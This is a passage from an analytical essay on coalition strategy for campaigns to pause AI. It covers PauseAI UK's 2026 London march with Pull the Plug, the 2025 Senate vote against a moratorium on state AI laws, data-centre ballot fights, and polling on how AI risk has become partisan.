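PauseAI UK tried an alliance of this kind for a march on 28 February 2026. Its main partner was Pull the Plug, a group started a few months earlier by Frieda Lurken, who had helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film. The marchers walked from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, then held an assembly in a church.

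PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, wanted the PauseAI and Pull the Plug brands to stay distinct, so each group had its own sign-up page and its own demand. PauseAI published its demand on its event page, and Pull the Plug published its own in *March Against The Machines*.

| | PauseAI UK | Pull the Plug |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Future AI, including extinction | Present harms to society |
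| Whom it addressed | Heads of AI companies | The British government |
| Demand | Say publicly that they would pause if every other developer did too, with independent auditors checking | Fund citizens' assemblies on AI and implement their decisions |

The demands do not conflict, but they could result in different policies. A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people to hear from experts and make recommendations. An assembly on AI might recommend a pause, or it might recommend using more AI in British hospitals.

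Miller said that when he asked people in AI safety about the plan beforehand, most of them liked broad coalitions in theory but had misgivings about working with an actual group. One person thought binding assemblies would probably be a disaster, given what much of the public believes about vaccines and nuclear power. Another replied that assembly members get paid time to study the subject and tend to reach reasonable conclusions. Someone else asked who ran Pull the Plug, because its website named nobody.

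#### How many came, and for what

About 300 people marched. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 in its press release, and Transformer reported an estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile *Spectator* article, counted 100 at the opening rally. A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK in *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". The highest figure came from a supporter and the lowest from an opponent, which is a reason to doubt both.

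*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is an account by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. About half the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's, but few speeches dealt with extinction. One speaker attacked monopolies, and another complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, which the protester did not consider a bad thing. The crowd chanted "Pause AI", but also "Stop the slop" and "CEOs, back in the basement". The protester felt that the march was mostly a general protest against big technology companies, and would probably not attend another that PauseAI organised with a group the protester disliked.

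At the protester's table in the assembly, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. A group that looks for unanimous agreement can end up with a demand that none of its members came to make. People at another table, for example, reported that they could all agree on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

PauseAI UK judged the march a great success and said that two historically opposed camps had worked together in roughly equal numbers. Newspapers including *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Independent* covered it. A full-time PauseAI volunteer thought that more people had come and that little of the message had been lost, but that news about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the war in Iran had reduced the coverage. These are the organisers' verdicts, and nobody surveyed the marchers. A short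 questionnaire at the church about why people had come and which demand they supported would have settled several of these disagreements.

#### Why it was not a test of the extinction message

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts this march with a larger petition against a data centre, as if the march's turnout showed how many people extinction warnings can mobilise. But a group focused on present harms did half the organising, and its sign-up page did not mention extinction.

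Nobody knows how many of the 300 came for each group. PauseAI UK says the split was equal, while one marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Miller thought many people had come for both, so even 150 was slightly low for PauseAI. If about 150 came for PauseAI, that was still more than the few dozen it attracted the previous summer. But its claim that attendance at its protests doubles roughly every seven months looks weaker, and Miller accepted that the joint figure may overstate the trend.

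The size of the crowd may also be weak evidence of either message's appeal. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports that, despite the organisers' leafleting, virtually everyone at that protest knew somebody else who was going. If the same was true in London, the partnership increased turnout by bringing together two sets of friends, and would have done so whatever the speakers talked about.

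Later in 2026 the groups held separate events, which come a little closer to allowing a comparison. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that in September, after researchers at leading companies had warned publicly about extinction, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November and that hundreds joined a march by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion on 5 December.

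*Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug's call for the December march, gave reasons including misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and damage to the environment, but not extinction. The form asked people to choose a bloc to march with, such as climate, anti-racist or trade union, and anyone who feared extinction would have had to tick "Other". PauseAI, which talked mainly about extinction, therefore drew at least as many people as Pull the Plug, which left it out. The two rallies also differed in many other ways, and PauseAI had just had two months of helpful news. Still, the comparison does show that PauseAI no longer needed a partner to draw a large crowd.

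### A joint effort that won

The London marchers did not win either demand, but in July 2025 a much broader alliance defeated a proposal in the United States Senate to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years.

Senator Ted Cruz had put the proposal forward, and Republicans had included it in President Trump's tax and spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority for major technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, and reported that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws slowed American companies down and made it harder to compete with China (Newser, *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*). A later version let states keep regulating AI if they gave up federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure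 (PBS, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. They had different reasons:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted states to be able to protect children online, and musicians and other performers from AI copies of their voices and faces.
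- Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, defended state consumer protection, including laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.
- Consumer groups objected to what they saw as a gift to the technology industry, and Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) described members and allies telephoning their senators.

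None of these reasons is about extinction, but people who fear extinction gained as much from the result as anybody, because states could still pass laws on catastrophic risks. California passed one, SB 53, later that year.

#### How close the alliance came to splitting

Two days before the vote, the alliance looked likely to lose Blackburn. She and Cruz had agreed on a compromise that would shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. It offered her most of what she had publicly asked for. Neither exemption covered state laws on catastrophic risks, so people who wanted such laws would have lost an ally, and the ban would still have applied to those laws.

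She abandoned the deal within 24 hours. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes her telling the Senate that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". That Monday evening, she and Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the ban altogether, with Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey as co-sponsors. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 early the next morning, 1 July.

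The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it had been before the vote. Only four Republican senators had spoken out against the ban from the beginning, so most of the Republicans who voted to remove it had kept quiet or supported it until the compromise failed. Blackburn's change of mind mattered more than the last 40 votes. A campaigner hoping to repeat this success should identify the member of the alliance whom the other side will try to win over with a compromise, and make sure the other members speak to that person before they accept it.

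#### Why blocking a measure is easier than passing one

People can unite against a measure without agreeing on what should replace it. Suppose 100 senators belong to four groups of 25. One group cares about children, another about performers, a third about fraud and the last about catastrophic risks. Each group likes the state laws on its own subject and would rather have no federal law than a federal law on any of the other three subjects.

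If somebody proposes to abolish all the state laws, every group loses something, so all 100 senators vote against it. If somebody then proposes a federal law on catastrophic risks, it fails with only 25 votes, even though no senator has changed their opinions. The senators could trade votes to pass a package, but they would have to negotiate its contents first, whereas they could block the first proposal without negotiating anything.

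Cantwell's comments after the vote show how little the allies had agreed on. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes her hoping for a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI. Someone who wants to pause AI could side with her against the moratorium on state AI laws but would have to oppose her on the framework.

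Campaigners for a pause want to block a technology, but to do that they need to pass a law, because companies are free to build superintelligence unless a government forbids it. The Senate vote is therefore a poor guide to how large an alliance for a prohibition could become. It is a better guide to defending existing laws, and that work continues after a victory because the White House has kept looking for a way to override state laws.

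### Local fights over data centres

Opponents of a data centre have the easier task, because the company usually needs permission to build and they only have to block it. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

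No campaign about extinction has a record like that, which is a reason to join in. Whether joining would reduce the risk of extinction depends on how much of the refused computing power companies build elsewhere. A company that ran short might also reserve what it had for training its most advanced systems, and its customers would then notice the shortage before its researchers did.

We can estimate the delay a successful campaign would cause. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year. If opponents reduce it to a fraction *f* of what companies had planned, companies reach any given level log₂(1/*f*) years late. The numbers in the table are invented.

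| Planned computing power that opponents block | Share of it that companies build elsewhere | Computing power lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% | About 4 months |
| 20% | 80% | 4% | About 3 weeks |
| 50% | None | 50% | 1 year |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | Just under 2 months |

Even blocking half of all planned construction, with nothing built elsewhere, would cause a delay of only a year. If companies can move most of their projects, the delay is so short that a campaigner who cares only about extinction would do better to work on something else. The estimate ignores efficiency improvements, which would shorten the delay further, and political effects. Forty lost votes might make legislators more willing to regulate AI companies, which could matter more than the lost computing power, but nobody has measured this effect.

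Extinction-focused groups have responded differently to opposition to data centres. ControlAI refuses to support data centre moratoriums. Sherman would welcome the residents as part of a larger movement. PauseAI UK has marched beside opponents of data centres. Transformer reported that the environmental group Global Action Plan, which supported the London march, coordinated several protests against British data centres that weekend.

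#### Whether to correct false claims about water

Many people who fear extinction from AI think concern about its water use is exaggerated, and the protester who wrote about the London march called that concern dumb. People who hold this view disagree about whether to tell their allies.

One supporter of a pause, who wants AI safety groups to build a mass movement, argues that correcting people's misconceptions does more harm than good. Even when a correction is well meant, the supporter says, people hear that the uneducated public is wrong again and lucky to have experts to put it right. The supporter would still have campaigners correct misconceptions, but only after acknowledging the broader complaint that companies build with no concern for the people who live nearby and very few rules to restrain them.

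That advice is sensible about tone, but it doesn't tell a campaigner what to do with a leaflet that contains a false number. Campaigners can say nothing about an inaccurate placard without endorsing it. But if they print the same claim, or invite a speaker to make it from the group's own stage, they will lose credibility on extinction when an opponent checks the figure. The group needs to get such claims right because extinction is harder to believe.

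Residents may also be right to worry about their own town's water, because a data centre that uses a tiny share of a country's water could still strain the supply of a small place in a dry region. Before correcting anyone, a visiting campaigner should find out how much water the proposed data centre would use and where that water would come from.

### Choosing how closely to work together

Groups that agree on an opponent but not on a demand can hold an event together, as PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug did. If they also agree on a demand, they can sign a joint statement.

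Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* is an example of a shared platform. Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August 2026, organised the walkout on 20 October with 18 partners. These included National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race, which had organised the protest outside Anthropic. Their only demand was "Freeze AI Now". The appeal opened with people inside AI companies saying that AI might kill everyone, then mentioned stolen work, lost jobs, the climate and surveillance.

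A coalition with roots in other movements chose to lead with extinction, although the usual advice is to start with familiar harms. Six weeks of news coverage of the warnings gave it a reason to do so. But people can still bring their own concerns to a protest, whatever the shared text says. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, with signs including "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

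A shared event takes less negotiation, so it suits groups that don't yet know each other. It also leaves each group free to say everything it believes. In the discussion of the geoengineering researcher's essay, one worry was that coalition members would censor themselves for fear that their allies would find a true statement weird. Separate leaflets and demands make such self-censorship less likely.

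#### Who speaks

Speakers set the tone of a march more than the marchers do. The London protester suspected that most of the speakers had come through the other groups, which would explain why a crowd with so many PauseAI placards heard so little about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a legal case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI in her speech. She was a puzzling choice for a rally about pausing AI, though she would have suited one about corporate power.

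Partners can avoid this by agreeing beforehand how many speakers each group will choose. They could also ask every speaker to connect their subject to AI and to finish with one of the demands. An illustrator could still talk about copyright, but listeners would know what she wanted done about it.

They should discuss chants at the same time. PauseAI UK's volunteers debated at length whether "techbro" was a useful word, but only after the march. During the march, one marcher had tried to bring the crowd back to superintelligence with their own chant, "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI". It caught on near the front, but the protester who complained about the lack of attention to extinction never heard it. Everyone would have heard it if the organisers had given it to the person with the microphone.

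#### Who may quote whom

A group should not claim its partners' supporters as its own. In its press release, PauseAI wrote that more than 300 people had marched to demand that company heads support a pause. Many of them had signed up through a page that asked for citizens' assemblies instead. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer also wrote that the marchers were asking for a pause. Still, PauseAI could have avoided the problem by writing that more than 300 people marched and that PauseAI demanded a pause.

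The rest of the release is a better model. It quotes a Pull the Plug spokesperson on harm to children and ends with a list of what each organisation stands for, so a journalist can tell what each group wants. Partners could also agree on one attendance figure, since reporters who hear 300 from one organiser and 500 from another may believe neither.

Campaigns also need to take care when quoting people who are not partners. Irreplaceable's page quotes Dario Amodei on slowing the pace at which companies improve their models. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies the walkout was aimed at, and slowing down is less than freezing. It is fair to use the quotation as evidence that even he sees a danger, but not to present him as a supporter of the freeze.

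Anyone who speaks for a coalition can embarrass every group in it. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. An organisation cannot dismiss another group's spokesperson, so it should look up what that person has said before appearing with them.

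#### When to leave

Partners in a joint campaign can more easily agree on reasons for leaving it before they have quarrelled. The clearest reason is violence. After somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, reporters found that the man police had arrested had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI immediately condemned the attack. It could not have vetted everyone who posted there, but a written commitment to nonviolence from every partner would let a group withdraw immediately if another partner excused an attack.

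A group should also leave if its partners ask it to stop mentioning extinction, or if they adopt a demand that would make the group's own demand harder to win. For example, a partner might want governments to make companies release their most advanced models for anyone to use, and a later ban could not recall the copies. Disliking a partner's other opinions is a weaker reason to leave. The London protester objected to leaflets against "designer babies", which the organisers had not approved and which had nothing to do with a pause.

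Some supporters will leave over such things anyway, and a group needs to know how many. PauseAI UK kept its own list of the people who signed up on its page in February, so it could count how many of them came back in November and compare that with how many returned after a protest it had organised alone. The list would also let it stay in touch with the people it had recruited if it ended a partnership.

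## Guarding against capture and identification with one party

A group can leave a joint campaign that goes wrong, but it has fewer options when the problem is among its own members or in what the public thinks it stands for. The group may be captured, meaning that more popular causes take over its agenda. Its members may all support "AI safety" but mean different things by it, and come into conflict when a decision forces them to choose a definition. Or one political party may adopt the issue, which may lead the other party's supporters to reject it.

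### How more popular causes take over

Leicht thinks any popular movement for AI safety is likely to be captured. Arguments about loss of control have not attracted a mass following, so he expects organisers to recruit people by appealing to worries about jobs and the environment and to dislike of technology companies. Those concerns are easier to campaign on, and he thinks they could turn the movement into an "everything bagel of populist commitments" before the 2028 presidential election. Breaking up a company would also be a victory that members could see, unlike a fall in the risk of extinction.

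A group can be captured without anyone planning it. In a hypothetical example, a group starts with 1,000 members who all put extinction risk first. Another 1,000 people join each year, and 30% of them put extinction risk first.

| Years since the start | Members | Members who put extinction first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 65% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 53% |
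| 3 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 48% |

After three years, the people who put extinction first are a minority, even though their number has almost doubled and nobody has changed their mind. If members elect the leaders, those who favour other causes can now win. If half the recruits instead put extinction first, which is roughly David Gould's estimate for PauseAI, the share of members who do so falls towards 50% but never below it. Letting leaders choose their own successors makes it harder for members to change the group's priorities, but no harder for donors to do so.

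Groups with other causes can also take over a name. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, people who feared extinction called their subject "AI safety" until groups with smaller concerns adopted the term. They moved to "AI alignment" and lost that term too, and Yudkowsky coined "AI notkilleveryoneism". The essay accuses the other groups of borrowing the authority of the scientists who warn about extinction, but a term's meaning can also broaden simply because more people use it. One supporter of PauseAI thinks its name is harder to distort because it contains the policy. The name does protect the demand for a pause, but a group called PauseAI could make that demand purely to save jobs.

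Capture matters most when politicians respond to the movement. Leicht points out that many policies would satisfy people who want "AI regulation" without making extinction less likely. A legislator who sees a crowd with placards about several AI risks can pass the easiest of these policies and claim to have listened. Leaders can look for early signs of capture by checking their own records for which demand their spokespeople mention first and what their staff spent the past month on.

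The narrow organisations that Leicht prefers would prevent this kind of takeover, since a musicians' group that campaigns on copyright has no extinction agenda to lose. But if the same AI safety donors fund several such groups, anyone who traces the funding will find the connection. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice from groups that the major donors fund.

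### Support that opponents call manufactured

The officials' suspicion is behind Leicht's second objection to building a movement. Legislators listen to 5,000 activists as a sign of what many more voters think, since they don't need the activists' own votes. If opponents can show that donors recruited the activists, legislators will no longer see them as a sign of wider opinion, and people who would have objected to AI anyway will lose credibility too. Leicht thinks this nearly mattered in 2025, when the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters couldn't dismiss the opposition as a donors' project, because PauseAI's part in it was tiny compared with Steve Bannon's.

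*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in a partisan newsletter, claims that effective altruists founded the advocacy group Humans First and now hide their role. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. The article says that the people on the group's early Instagram account were almost all staff of organisations linked to effective altruism. Because the article is hostile, it is better evidence that opponents make this accusation than that the accusation is true.

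John Sherman of the AI Risk Network, who came to AI safety from outside, was angry with Leicht. He asked whether any mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses, and said that people believe their neighbours far more than they believe experts. He also thought it was wrong for a small group in San Francisco to decide who hears about a danger to everyone's children. Leicht replied that he objected only to organisations building public involvement strategically, not to people getting involved. He added that if the public cares as much as Sherman says, nobody needs to build a movement.

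Paid organising does not by itself make support fake. Trade unions pay organisers, and civil rights groups trained activists, yet their members' grievances were real. People who care about an issue often do nothing until someone organises them. Support becomes fake when a group invents members or hides who funds it, so a group can answer much of the charge of fakery by publishing its donors and saying how many of its members are unpaid.

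Polls by independent organisations also help, because no donor chose the respondents for their views. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. That makes it hard to argue that donors invented public support for regulation, though a particular group's supporters could still be fake.

Some people who want to stop superintelligence have another reason for wanting effective altruists to step back. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should lead instead. Opponents would find new leaders harder to attack, but they would also be able to exploit a public struggle over who leads.

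### Whether radicals help or hurt moderates

Leicht also expects moderates to get the blame for what radicals do. Few people know AI safety well enough to tell its organisations apart, so a reckless protest could discredit experts who negotiate quietly with officials. He thinks the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had given money to the field, has already harmed it in this way.

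Sociologists call the influence of radicals on moderates the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates. Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations received more money from outside donors as Black radicals became more prominent in the 1960s. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate animal rights or climate group more if they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because those tactics made the moderates look reasonable. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

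Social Change Lab found something similar outside the laboratory when it surveyed the same people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Violence can have the opposite effect. Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white American voters towards the Republicans.

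If these results carry over to AI, calling for a ban on superintelligence would not by itself make audits look like a sensible middle position. Radicals also help moderates only if people can tell the two groups apart. The experiments made this easy by describing both groups, and most British adults had heard of Just Stop Oil. Leicht accepts that radicals can help when this condition is met, but doubts that the AI safety movement can meet it, because the same donors often fund both protesters and policy experts. His worry would be less serious if the two groups had separate staff, offices and donors.

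The petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026 could support either side. If Leicht is right, such an attack will damage every group that warns about extinction. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. On that view, discouraging a movement leaves angry people with no political outlet. One attack isn't enough evidence to tell whether a larger movement would have calmed the attacker or attracted more people like him.

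### When a shared word hides a disagreement

*Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) describes an alliance that holds together because its members misunderstand each other. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, talked to about 30 people for an hour or more each about what they meant by "consciousness". Nearly all of them agreed that it was valuable, but he remembers 17 different answers about what it was, from introspection to being awake. He says that more than 80% of the people he told about the others' answers seemed surprised.

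Critch calls this a conflationary alliance. It grows as people attach more ideas to the word. A clear definition would break it into factions, so members tend to resist one, deliberately or out of habit. Critch reported the conversations from memory with few notes, and one reader objected that this method can't support his conclusion about consciousness. The idea of a conflationary alliance doesn't depend on that conclusion, and he suggests "safety" and "alignment" as other possible cases.

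Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, reports a split of this kind in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*. Company heads and people who wanted to stop superintelligence were both able to sign the 2023 extinction statement because "mitigating the risk" might mean building superintelligence carefully before a rival does, or not building it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence ruled out the first meaning. Tegmark offered it to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

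One reader welcomed the split as the end of a conflationary alliance, since people who want to build superintelligence soon and people who want to prevent it were never working for the same thing. Others disliked the question in Tegmark's title because they feared that researchers who might have quietly changed their minds would now defend their side. Both reactions are reasonable, but governments could not act until the split happened, because no law can both permit and forbid the race to superintelligence.

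The newer statement also leaves room for disagreement between supporters who never want superintelligence and those who want it once it is safe. Several readers thought this difference could be resolved later, because both groups want the same thing until a prohibition is in force. Tegmark wants to leave the definitions for later too. He compares the ban to laws against child pornography. Experts worked out the exact wording of those laws after the public had agreed that some ban was necessary.

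That comparison works only if people agree on the clear cases. Legislators who argued about age limits had examples of material that everyone wanted to forbid, but no superintelligence exists yet to serve as an example. An OpenAI employee refused to sign partly because superintelligence has no agreed definition, and predicted that a prohibition would drive developers to work in secret.

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had to define superintelligence. As Cappelletti summarises it, the ban covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. People who agreed on the word may still disagree about an AI that outdoes every scientist but cannot act without permission. President Trump added to the confusion on 22 September 2026, when he told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed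 "super intelligence". If people adopted the new name, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI, including chatbots.

The phrase "human control" may be the next to hide a disagreement. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A supporter of a ban and a company that offers an off switch could each claim that this majority agrees with them. Allies can find out early whether they mean the same thing by asking each other whether a specific system would count as under human control.

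### The astronomer with opinions on zoning

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from July 2026, warns against another way of losing supporters. It compares a campaigner on AI to an astronomer who has found an asteroid with an even chance of striking Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how real the asteroid is when she has attention to spare, and will start to think of it as one more political cause.

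The essay accepts that AI safety has to be political, because it asks governments for licences, limits on computing power and treaties. It calls everything else "hobby politics", including opinions on immigration, housing and the Middle East. Such opinions use up credibility with people who don't already agree, and other campaigners on AI share the cost. The essay proposes three rules:

- Organisations should take no position on unrelated subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety.
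- The more public a person's role, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

One reader offered Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, as a counterexample, because he writes about almost everything and nobody doubts that he takes climate change seriously. The essayist replied that Stallman had repeatedly hurt his own causes by putting people off. Neither had any measurements, but the essay's advice takes little effort to follow.

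It also differs from presenting AI risks together, because deepfakes and lost jobs come from AI, while zoning has nothing to do with asteroids. A campaigner could follow all three rules while talking about jobs, children and extinction, or break them while asking only for a ban on superintelligence. Some cases fall in between. One participant in a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in March 2024 recalled that the most talented speaker condemned the violence that AI companies were doing to Palestine. She was talking about AI companies, but listeners who disagreed with her about the Middle East had a reason not to come to the next protest.

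### How climate change became a party issue

The essay's main evidence is climate change, which divided Americans by party despite having what the essay calls the most universal message imaginable. The essay says this happened because industries that stood to lose money spent decades portraying climate as a left-wing cause, the remedies resembled what the left already wanted, and activists took up every other cause as well. Only the last of these reasons supports a rule against taking up other causes.

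Climate change was once a much less partisan issue. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In 1997 Gallup found that about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

Fossil fuel companies tried to create doubt in those years, but this may not be how most voters formed their opinions. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed more than 8,000 American news stories and found that sceptics received little attention. Democratic politicians appeared far more often than sceptics and mostly called for action, so Republicans could learn from ordinary news that climate was the other party's issue. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins studied changes in public concern between 2002 and 2010,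 and also found that politicians' statements and votes had a large effect, as did the state of the economy. The industry lobbied and funded some of the politicians whom voters were following, so these findings don't clear it of responsibility.

The Green New Deal, the best-known attempt to combine climate with other causes, came too late to explain the partisan split over climate. It added guaranteed jobs and health care to climate policy, and became prominent in late 2018. That December, Abel Gustafson and colleagues found that 64% of Republican voters supported it, when few had heard of it and the survey described mainly its clean-energy policies. By April 2019, after months of criticism from Republican politicians and Fox News, only 44% did. These voters may have turned against its sponsors, or learned that it went beyond clean energy.

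Combining policies can also win support. Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found in 2020 that Americans overall preferred climate plans that included measures such as a higher minimum wage. So the research most strongly supports cues from party leaders as the reason climate became a partisan issue, with industry campaigns working partly through those cues. It gives the least support to the idea that taking up second causes was responsible. Staying quiet about housing is still sensible, but it would not have kept the climate campaign from becoming partisan if one party's leaders had made the issue theirs anyway.

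The comparison with climate also mostly reflects American politics. Readers of Tegmark's post pointed out that climate action has support across parties in most countries. A reader of the second-cause essay added that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour it. AI also differs from climate in that the heads of leading AI companies have asked for safeguards. Cappelletti notes that Trump's resistance to safeguards puts him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. But AI companies and investors have spent large sums on electing friendly politicians, so they could still campaign against a ban as oil companies did against carbon taxes.

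### The left and the right in 2026

Sanders has become the most prominent American politician to warn about extinction, but much of the left does not believe him. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips describes critics who call such warnings "criti-hype". The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the term in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna see AI as elaborate autocomplete and warnings of existential risk as a scam. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit".

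Phillips agrees that the industry has a record of hype and that earlier predictions of doom were wrong. But he points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf was real. He wants unions and governments to confront the danger and not to treat whistleblowers as part of a publicity campaign.

This dispute makes it harder for the left to adopt extinction risk as its own, but it could also produce a conflationary alliance, in which someone who thinks AI barely works and someone who thinks it could kill everyone march together against OpenAI but disagree about whether a ban on superintelligence has any value. In the discussion of the second-cause essay, its author gave this as a reason for caution about joining the left. A left-wing reader replied that safety researchers' distrust of the left had already done damage by leading some of them to join AI companies and speed up the AI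 race.

Trump opposes slowing down AI because he fears that China will gain an advantage. A Daily Caller News Foundation commentary claims that rules inspired by effective altruists would strengthen the Chinese Communist Party. Yet some Republicans are worried about AI. In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI for loss of control and other dangers. They also worked together on a bill to keep companion chatbots away from children. Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the moratorium, mainly cited harm to children and performers. The second-cause essay gives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as further examples, and notes that Trump himself called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024.

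Campaigners may find Hawley and Blackburn easier to reach through familiar harms than Sanders's bill suggests. A reader of a Transformer article thought extinction and permanent dependence on government payments would both horrify the populist right, if campaigners described them in its own terms. But in June 2026 Sanders also proposed a one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock to finance a public wealth fund. A Republican who could accept the ban might see it and the tax as parts of the same programme.

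Organisers can make the problem worse by their choice of allies. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends meeting people in unions, churches and movements such as No Kings. Churches and unions have members from both parties, but No Kings organises protests against Trump, and a campaign that recruits there will look like part of the opposition. Protest marches need not be left-wing. In an online discussion, one participant answered the claim that protest is a leftist medium by pointing to the March for Life, an annual rally against abortion that has drawn more than 100,000 people for over twenty years.

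### Whether the narrow message has stayed less partisan

Keeping extinction apart from other AI risks does not seem to have protected it from party politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026 and finds that worry rose almost entirely among liberals, so the two sides no longer worry to a similar degree.

The table compares that result with answers to broader questions. Pew Research Center asked about AI in daily life (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked in early summer whether AI was advancing too quickly, and the AP-NORC poll asked a similar question in late September. YouGov also asked how serious the risks were (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The figures on ending humanity are split by ideology, between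 liberals and conservatives, while the others are split by party, between Democrats and Republicans.

| Opinion | When | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
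| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

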